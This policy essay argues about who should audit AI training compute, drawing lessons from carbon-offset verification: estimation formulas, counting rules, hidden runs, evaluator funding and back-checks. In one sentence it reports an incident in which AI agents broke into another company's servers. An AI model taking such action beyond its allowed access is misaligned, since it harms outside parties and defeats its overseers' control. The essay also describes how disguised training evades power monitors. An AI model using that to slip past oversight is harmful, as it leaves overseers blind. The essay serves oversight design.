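Two experts who forecast different amounts of forest loss may never settle their disagreement, because nobody can observe the same forest without the project. Compute audits have an advantage because a training run uses a definite number of operations, and better records should bring auditors who disagree closer to that number. But the auditors must first agree on which operations to count, and somebody still has to make a second measurement.

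### Two ways to estimate compute

In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) describes two standard methods. One works from the hardware:

compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the average share of their peak speed that chips achieve. It is below 100% because chips spend some of the time waiting for data or for each other. For example, 4,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second (about the same as Nvidia's H100), would perform 3.11 × 10²⁵ operations if they trained a model for 90 days at full speed. At 40% utilisation they would perform 1.24 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, and at 30% they would perform 9.3 × 10²⁴, which is below it.

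An auditor can count chips and days fairly easily, but utilisation is harder to check. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research arm, gives a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models. For these 4,000 chips, that means a total between 6.2 × 10²⁴ and 1.87 × 10²⁵ operations.

The other method works from the model's architecture. It needs the number of parameters, which are the values a model adjusts as it learns, and the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in its training data. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, the formula is:

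compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. If the model in the example has 100 billion parameters and learned from 15.5 trillion tokens, the formula gives 9.3 × 10²⁴, the same as the hardware method at 30% utilisation. (Some models use only part of their parameters on each token, and then only the active ones count.)

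Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They want AI developers to report both figures and regulators to use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If a developer reported 1.24 × 10²⁵ from its hardware and 9.3 × 10²⁴ from its architecture, the mean would be 1.07 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold.

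Comparing the two figures is a good way to find mistakes but not fraud, because the developer supplies the inputs to both. A developer that understates both its token count and its utilisation by 20% will report two figures that agree. An auditor therefore needs at least one record from someone other than the developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that cloud companies already record chip-hours and power use for billing. But a developer that owns its data centres has no such outside record.

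### Meters and misreported readings

Chemical plants in the carbon market measured the gas they burned, so their credits can be used to test whether physical measurement keeps claims accurate. The results are mixed. Probst and colleagues estimate that 68% of the HFC-23 credits were real, a far higher share than for forests or cookstoves, but that only 16% were real for SF6, which plants also burned on site.

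At 68%, the plants burned about 1.5 tonnes of gas for every tonne they would have made without credits. At 16%, they burned about six. A perfect meter would have confirmed all of those tonnes, including the ones that existed only because of the credits. The SF6 figure comes from two Russian projects. *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) found that waste generation at those projects reached up to 85 times the standard international value, while the increases at the HFC-23 plants were more moderate. The gap between 68% and 16% therefore mostly reflects how much extra gas the plants made, so the 68% is weak evidence that metering makes credits reliable.

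A compute report doesn't depend on how much an AI developer would have computed anyway, so it can't fail in quite the same way as a carbon offset. But auditors could still misreport the amount of compute used, as auditors in Gujarat misreported pollution readings that anyone with the right instrument could have repeated.

However, a second measurement doesn't always settle the matter. Russian oil companies faced penalties for flaring, or burning off, more than 5% of the gas that came up with their oil. Kollmuss and colleagues report that the companies often estimated the amount instead of measuring it. Satellite estimates of flaring were much higher than those from any Russian source, partly because the satellite method overestimated it and partly because the national statistics were too low. Regulators could face a similar problem with compute if a company that has a reason to stay below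 a legal limit estimates its own figure, and outsiders have only a rough estimate to compare it with.

### Which operations count

In the example with 4,000 chips, both utilisation figures could be correct. During training, chips often save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later, which engineers call recomputation. If the chips repeat the whole prediction step, they perform eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. They then perform 1.24 × 10²⁵ operations, or 40% of their peak, but the architecture formula counts only 9.3 × 10²⁴, or 30% of their peak.

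The Commission's guidelines let AI developers leave out recomputation, which puts this model below the threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would count recomputation, putting the model above the threshold. More accurate measurement can't resolve this disagreement, because both sides agree on which operations the chips performed.

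The same problem arises for other parts of a project. The table shows an invented model. Its developer also generated private training data, abandoned one training run and used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. A separate reward model scored the answers.

| Computation | Operations, × 10²⁴ | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
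|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 7.0 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private training data with a free, open model | 1.0 | Counts | Left out | Counts |
| Abandoned run that only taught the staff something | 3.0 | Left out | Left out | Counts |
| Training the reward model | 0.2 | Left out | Left out | Counts |
| Total | 12.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 12.7 |

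Each choice has sensible arguments for it. Erben and colleagues leave out the generated data because other models could reuse it, though they note that the AI Act counts generating such data. They compare abandoned experiments to earlier research, which benefits the whole field. Casper and colleagues reply that if rules leave out discarded work, developers can hide a substantial part of a project.

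The boundaries also affect how developers organise their work. The Commission does not count the computation used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible, so the developer in the table could lower its total from 9.5 to 8.5 × 10²⁴ by publishing that data, without doing any less computation. Casper and colleagues also exempt open resources, but they recognise this risk and suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released within, say, six months before the project began.

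Their main concern is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. They point out that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, whose outputs helped train V3. They credited an earlier draft of the Commission's guidelines with counting the computation used to train such teacher models, but the final version exempts it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had recommended leaving it out.

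Some boundary rules bring back counterfactual questions. The Commission's general rule is to count computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, and Casper and colleagues would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society. To apply either rule in a doubtful case, an auditor may have to ask how capable the model would have been without that work. Erben and colleagues oppose a safety exemption because safety training can also make a model more capable. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a broader definition than any of these, counting every computation that could have changed the model, traced back to the point where a person significantly changed the input. That definition closes many loopholes, but applying it would require a complete history of the data.

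Compute rules can avoid most of these questions by listing activities, as the table does, and counting all the operations in each, but carbon credits can't, because a credit has no meaning without a baseline.

Later changes to a model can also make it unclear which compute to count. If a company changes someone else's model three times, each time using a quarter of the original training compute, it becomes a provider under the one-third rule in the European Commission's *General FAQ* only if regulators count the changes together. Developers may also keep training their own models after release, and Erben and colleagues point out that the run then has no clear end.

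Casper and colleagues want developers to file itemised reports that explain each inclusion, exemption and estimate. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows what such a report could look like. It gives a total of about 61,000 chip-hours, including about 1,000 for failed runs, calibration and pilots. It separately lists roughly 3,500 chip-hours for generating training tasks and $2,800 for access to other companies' models. Readers who would also count these can add the 3,500 hours to the total, but they can't easily convert the $2,800 into operations. This is one reason Casper and colleagues propose a separate threshold for cost.

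### Runs missing from the report

An auditor can use an itemised report to check only the runs it lists. To find out whether a developer has left any out, the auditor has to start from the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls this compute accounting, in which the auditor estimates how much all the chips computed and checks that the declared uses account for nearly all of it.

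Suppose the developer in the first example owns 20,000 chips, of which the declared run used 4,000. Over 90 days, it has 1.8 million chip-days. A hidden run of 10²⁵ operations at 60% utilisation would take about 193,000 of them, or 11%. To rule out such a run, the auditor would have to account for at least 89% of the chips' time. For a company with 200,000 chips, the figure rises to 99%.

Honest developers will have gaps in their accounts too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer that declares a run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ because of recomputation. An auditor who saw only the total couldn't tell whether the extra 0.5 × 10²⁵ operations were recomputation or a hidden run. Chips that serve customers are also hard to account for, since their utilisation can be anywhere from below 1% to around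 90%, depending on the work. And a developer could rent chips from several cloud companies, so that no single company's records show the whole run.

Sensors could help find hidden training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current that chips drew while idle, training or answering users. He fitted a model to the permitted work (everything except training) and tested whether it could detect training that an operator had tried to disguise. When the operator alternated training with permitted work, the model detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds, and it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

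The method depends on a reference recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while the auditor is making the recording, the monitor can miss later training. C-Quest allegedly exploited a similar weakness when its employees repaired stoves in the homes that verifiers would rely on. An auditor could reduce the risk by supervising the recording.

It may also be possible to detect training from the power use of a whole data centre. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for the regular rhythm that training produces as chips repeat the same cycle of work. In simulations, this approach detected at least 96% of runs that the operator hadn't tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of eight ways to hide a run, only varying the work in each cycle to an extreme degree was effective, and even then at least 87%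 of runs observed for a day were caught. In small-scale tests, hiding a run this way also took roughly two to four times as much compute to train an equally good model, so a developer that did it would push the true total further above the threshold.

Both methods detect training but don't measure how many operations it takes, and an auditor can use them only at sites it knows about. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that would attach a verifiable receipt to each intermediate result, so that an auditor could add up all the computation behind a finished model. This would count the operations, but developers would have to train on these chips.

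Omissions can distort a compute report more than measurement errors. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two standard estimates differed by at most a factor of two. In the invented project, the choice of boundary changed the total by about half, and counting a large teacher model could multiply it several times. If a developer hides a run, all of that run's compute is missing from the report. An auditor should therefore establish which chips the developer used and what it ran on them before checking the arithmetic for any one model.

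## The argument from carbon offsets to AI compute audits paid for by developers

The carbon market's record suggests that AI developers shouldn't hire their own compute auditors. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. Project developers claimed far larger reductions than they achieved.
2. Accredited verifiers approved those claims.
3. Verifiers did so partly because project developers chose and paid them.
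4. An auditor hired by an AI developer would be in the same position. Its client chose it, might hire it again and controls what it sees, and the work leaves room for judgment.
5. Nothing about compute, or about the companies that use it, makes up for this.

If every step holds, auditors will tend to approve whatever compute figure suits the AI developer, and near a legal threshold that figure is too low.

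The first two steps hold for the project types that researchers have studied. The third is weaker. Payment probably biased verifiers to some extent, but generous rules and doubtful forecasts seem to have mattered more. There's also no reason to expect errors in compute reports to be as large as those in carbon claims, because much of the over-crediting came from baselines, which a compute report doesn't have.

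Evidence for the last two steps must come from related work, because compute audits barely exist. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers. At the lower levels, which include the best of current practice, they expect auditors to take the company's word for how much compute it used. They consider the third level very difficult today and the fourth infeasible. The closest existing equivalent to a compute auditor is therefore an outside evaluator who tests models for dangerous abilities or reviews a company's safety measures.

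### Who pays AI evaluators, and who lets them in

METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable models, says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. It relies on philanthropy and a small contract to advise the European AI Office, but the companies give it free use of their models, which Beth Barnes of METR lists among its conflicting incentives. According to METR's *Why donate?*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their companies, so large AI developers will sometimes cooperate with an evaluator they don't pay.

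In September 2026, Anthropic engaged the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Anthropic will pay Accenture, but thinks pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation, and concedes that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

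A month later Anthropic began giving a METR team access comparable to an employee's. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment, and the company can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Governments also run evaluators. Brundage and colleagues say the UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Epoch AI, which estimates companies' compute from outside, is funded mainly by donations. Its *Funders* page lists $22.7 million from the philanthropy Coefficient Giving in October 2026, and an earlier $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres.

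| Evaluator | Who pays | Who decides what it sees | Who decides what it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Donors | Anthropic | METR, apart from redactions that Anthropic requires |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No standard exists yet |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | Largely the AI developer, by agreement | The institute, within the terms of that agreement |
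| Epoch AI | Donors | Nobody, since it works mainly from public evidence | Epoch AI |

In three of the four rows, the AI developer strongly influences what the evaluator sees, whoever pays. Brundage and colleagues point out that an evaluator who wants to test the next model has to stay on good terms with its developer, and may soften its findings to do so. Ending client-pays would remove the fee as a motive for softening findings, but evaluators would still have a motive to protect their access to future models.

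METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that this section of the February 2026 report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR published that conclusion, and Anthropic still let METR's staff into the building in October. This is some evidence that an evaluator can criticize a developer without losing access, but it's only one case at one company, and no paid evaluator reviewed the same document for comparison.

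### Secrets and the people who keep them

A carbon verifier can visit households or buy satellite images, but a compute auditor mostly sees logs, and only if the AI developer gives access to them. Some companies consider this information among their most sensitive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of information the company can't publish, and presents evaluators as a way for someone outside the company to see such information anyway.

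That makes it difficult to check the auditor's work. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic why parts of a METR report on the company's AI research were missing. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the missing information could help competitors and declined to share it with the committee. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A regulator could still repeat a compute audit in private if it had the right to see what the first auditor saw.

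Auditors also rely on employees who are willing to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents broke into another company's servers, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. In their letter, the researchers added that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

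OpenAI gave no more specific reason, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The dispute had nothing to do with compute figures, but it matters here because the three researchers fear that the dismissals have made colleagues less willing to speak openly. If so, an evaluator will learn less even when nobody at the company gives it false information. Employees can easily hand over a log that the auditor asks for by name, but they may be slower to mention a training run that the auditor doesn't know about. An AI developer could reduce the problem by agreeing in writing, before the audit, what its staff may tell the auditor.

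### A market with ten clients

Measuring compute requires less judgment than forecasting deforestation. But the rules on which operations count, and the 30% margin that the European Commission allows, leave enough room to move some models across a threshold. Auditors are also likely to get repeat business, since Illinois will require an audit every year. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*.

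The number of clients makes the pressure worse than in the carbon market. Suppose an auditor that thinks only of money has *n* equally valuable clients, a refusal loses it one of them, and a suspension loses it all of them. Approving then pays whenever

chance of suspension < 1 ÷ *n*

A carbon verifier with 20 clients will refuse approval once the chance of suspension is above 5%, while an auditor with four AI developers as clients will keep approving until the chance reaches 25%.

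Accountants guard against this by limiting how much of an audit firm's income can come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors of frontier AI could meet such a limit. Suppose ten AI developers each need one audit a year at the same price. A firm with no other work must audit at least seven of them to keep each below 15% of its fees, which leaves too few clients for a second firm to meet the limit. The first firm would not depend heavily on any one client, but it would have no rival that could replace it or repeat its measurements.

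A large consultancy meets the limit easily, and a scandal could drive away clients in its other businesses. But Accenture also earns money by helping companies deploy AI, which gives it another reason to stay friendly with AI developers. The Illinois act requires auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent" of the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues note that it names no authority to approve auditors. If independence includes not relying on one client's fees, few specialist firms may qualify.

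### What carbon verifiers lacked

The final step of the argument, that nothing makes up for these pressures, is the easiest to dispute. Cloud companies and chip makers keep their own records, which an auditor can compare with the AI developer's account, whereas nobody has a record of which trees would have been cut down without an offset project. Even when an AI developer owns its data centres, purchase and electricity records may help. But these records are useful only if the auditor can get them, and an auditor working for the developer would probably need the developer's permission to ask a cloud company for them.

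AI developers are easier to supervise because there are so few of them, though this also makes auditors more dependent on each client. A small team could follow ten developers closely, with help from journalists, rivals and researchers such as those at Epoch AI, whereas nobody could know all of Verra's 2,000-plus projects well.

Regulators also have powers that carbon registries don't. Kariba's owner could leave Verra's registry, but an AI developer that wanted to escape the EU's rules would have to give up the European market. In California, where nobody is required to check the compute, the comparison with carbon offsets is fairer.

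American companies pay their own auditors, but the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the audits and funds its work with a compulsory fee on public companies and brokers, as Kalkar and colleagues describe. They also recall the credit ratings sold before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could try another. Defenders of client-pays often cite company accounts, but finance gives little support to client-pays unless somebody else inspects the auditor's work.

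All these protections come from people other than the auditor. A compute audit paid for by an AI developer could be reasonably accurate if a regulator obtains and uses outside records. But if the developer owns the hardware, reports compute use just below a threshold and faces no second check, the auditor has much the same incentives as a carbon verifier.

### Four ways to pay for an audit

Several proposals would require outside evaluation but let the company choose the evaluator. In June 2026 Anthropic published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a legislative framework that would require AI developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. According to Quartz (2026), it would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's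 chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training.

Mandatory testing prevents an AI developer from refusing evaluators, but it doesn't determine who chooses them. If testing is required only above a compute threshold, a company that reports a figure below 10²⁵ FLOP also avoids the evaluators who might have questioned that figure.

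California took a different approach in September 2026 with SB 813, a law that lets the state approve organisations as qualified verifiers. AI developers don't have to use one. Even if they had to, a list of approved firms would only narrow their choice of verifier, much as Verra's list does for carbon project developers.

A regulator could instead assign the auditor and bill the AI developer. Similarly, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can already require an expert review of a financial firm, appoint the reviewer itself, and charge the firm for it.

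Kalkar and colleagues would completely separate companies from their evaluators. Companies would pay a compulsory fee into a common fund, and an administrator controlled by neither side would select, assign and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among bids that met the technical requirements. An AI developer could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but couldn't propose one it preferred.

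The remaining option is a public inspectorate. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing and evaluation regimes and recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model tests, partly because the information is so sensitive. It suggests that private firms under public oversight may handle audits of governance and security more efficiently. A compute audit falls between the two. The method is close to ordinary auditing, since much of the work is comparing logs with bills, but the records are among the AI developer's most closely guarded secrets.

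| Design | Independence | Cost | Secrecy | Competence | With back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer chooses and pays | Weakest | Cheapest to set up | Few outsiders, all chosen by the company | The company can pick the most skilled firm or the most lenient | Large gain, because the auditor otherwise answers mainly to its client |
| Regulator assigns, AI developer pays | Better, if the client can't bargain over the fee | Much the same, plus a small office | Auditors may carry knowledge between rivals | Limited by the number of qualified firms | The regulator can stop assigning inaccurate auditors |
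| Levy into a common pool | Strong, though the industry can lobby over the fund's budget | A new institution | As with assignment | The fund can train new auditors | The same fund can pay for them |
| Public inspectorate | No tie to a client, but open to political pressure | Taxes or fees | Fewest private firms involved | Hard to match AI companies' salaries | Somebody outside the inspectorate must do them |

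All four designs rely on the auditor being careful and honest unless the audits are back-checked. Back-checks make even the first design resemble the system for company accounts. The last two designs also allow audits of an AI developer that claims to be below the threshold, because the fund or the inspectorate doesn't have to wait for the developer to hire an auditor.

Cost is a smaller obstacle than in the carbon market. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a basic audit of an AI developer's safety and security would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a deeper one $1 million or more. Audits at the highest levels, where compute accounting matters most, could cost several million dollars a year. If ten companies each needed a $5 million audit and a back-check at half that price, the total would be $75 million. New York's law treats an AI developer as large if its revenue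 is above $500 million. If all ten companies were above that level, the total would be less than 1.5% of their combined revenue, and the share would be far smaller for the leading companies. Smaller AI developers near the European threshold might need a reduced fee, and Kalkar and colleagues propose a sliding scale.

Competent auditors may be harder to find. Brundage and colleagues estimated that at the end of 2025 only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating frontier AI safety at specialist non-profits and government institutes. Barnes writes that the pay AI companies offer hurts METR's recruiting. An auditor who hopes to work for an AI developer next year has a reason to please it, even if a levy pays this year's salary. Cooling-off periods between the two jobs would help but would also shrink the pool of auditors.

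### What carries over from Gujarat

The system that reduced false pollution readings in Gujarat combined random assignment of auditors, a flat fee from a central fund, back-checks and a bonus for accuracy. The flat fee is the easiest part to apply to compute audits, but it has to cover the cost of proper work, and nobody yet knows what a full compute audit costs.

Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because the researchers had 233 plants to distribute. With ten AI developers and five qualified audit firms, each developer will soon learn what to expect from every auditor. If a developer can also rule out three of the five for conflicts of interest, because they employ its former staff or advise its rivals, it has nearly chosen its own auditor. Frequent rotation would prevent close relationships from forming, but it would also expose each company's secrets to more people who also work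 for its competitors. A regulator might do better to assign auditors for two or three years at a time and spend more on checking them.

Back-checks suit compute well because a finished training run doesn't change. A second team can recount its compute a year later, provided the law makes the AI developer keep its logs, whereas the engineers in Gujarat had to return quickly because pollution changes from day to day. The second team should start from different evidence, such as cloud bills or electricity records, so that a false log doesn't mislead both teams.

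Compute audits also need a higher rate of repeat checks. In Gujarat, engineers repeated a random 20% of readings, so an auditor who took 30 readings had about a 0.1% chance that none would be repeated. For an auditor who does two compute audits a year, each with a 20% chance of being repeated, the chance that neither is repeated is 64%. Because there are so few audits, a regulator should repeat at least the main calculations in every one.

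The accuracy bonus needs the most care. Two honest teams' compute totals can differ by a third because one counts recomputation and the other doesn't, so a bonus for agreement would reward an auditor for guessing which method the second team will use. The fund should pay the bonus only for quantities the rules leave no choice about how to count, such as the number of chips and the hours they ran.
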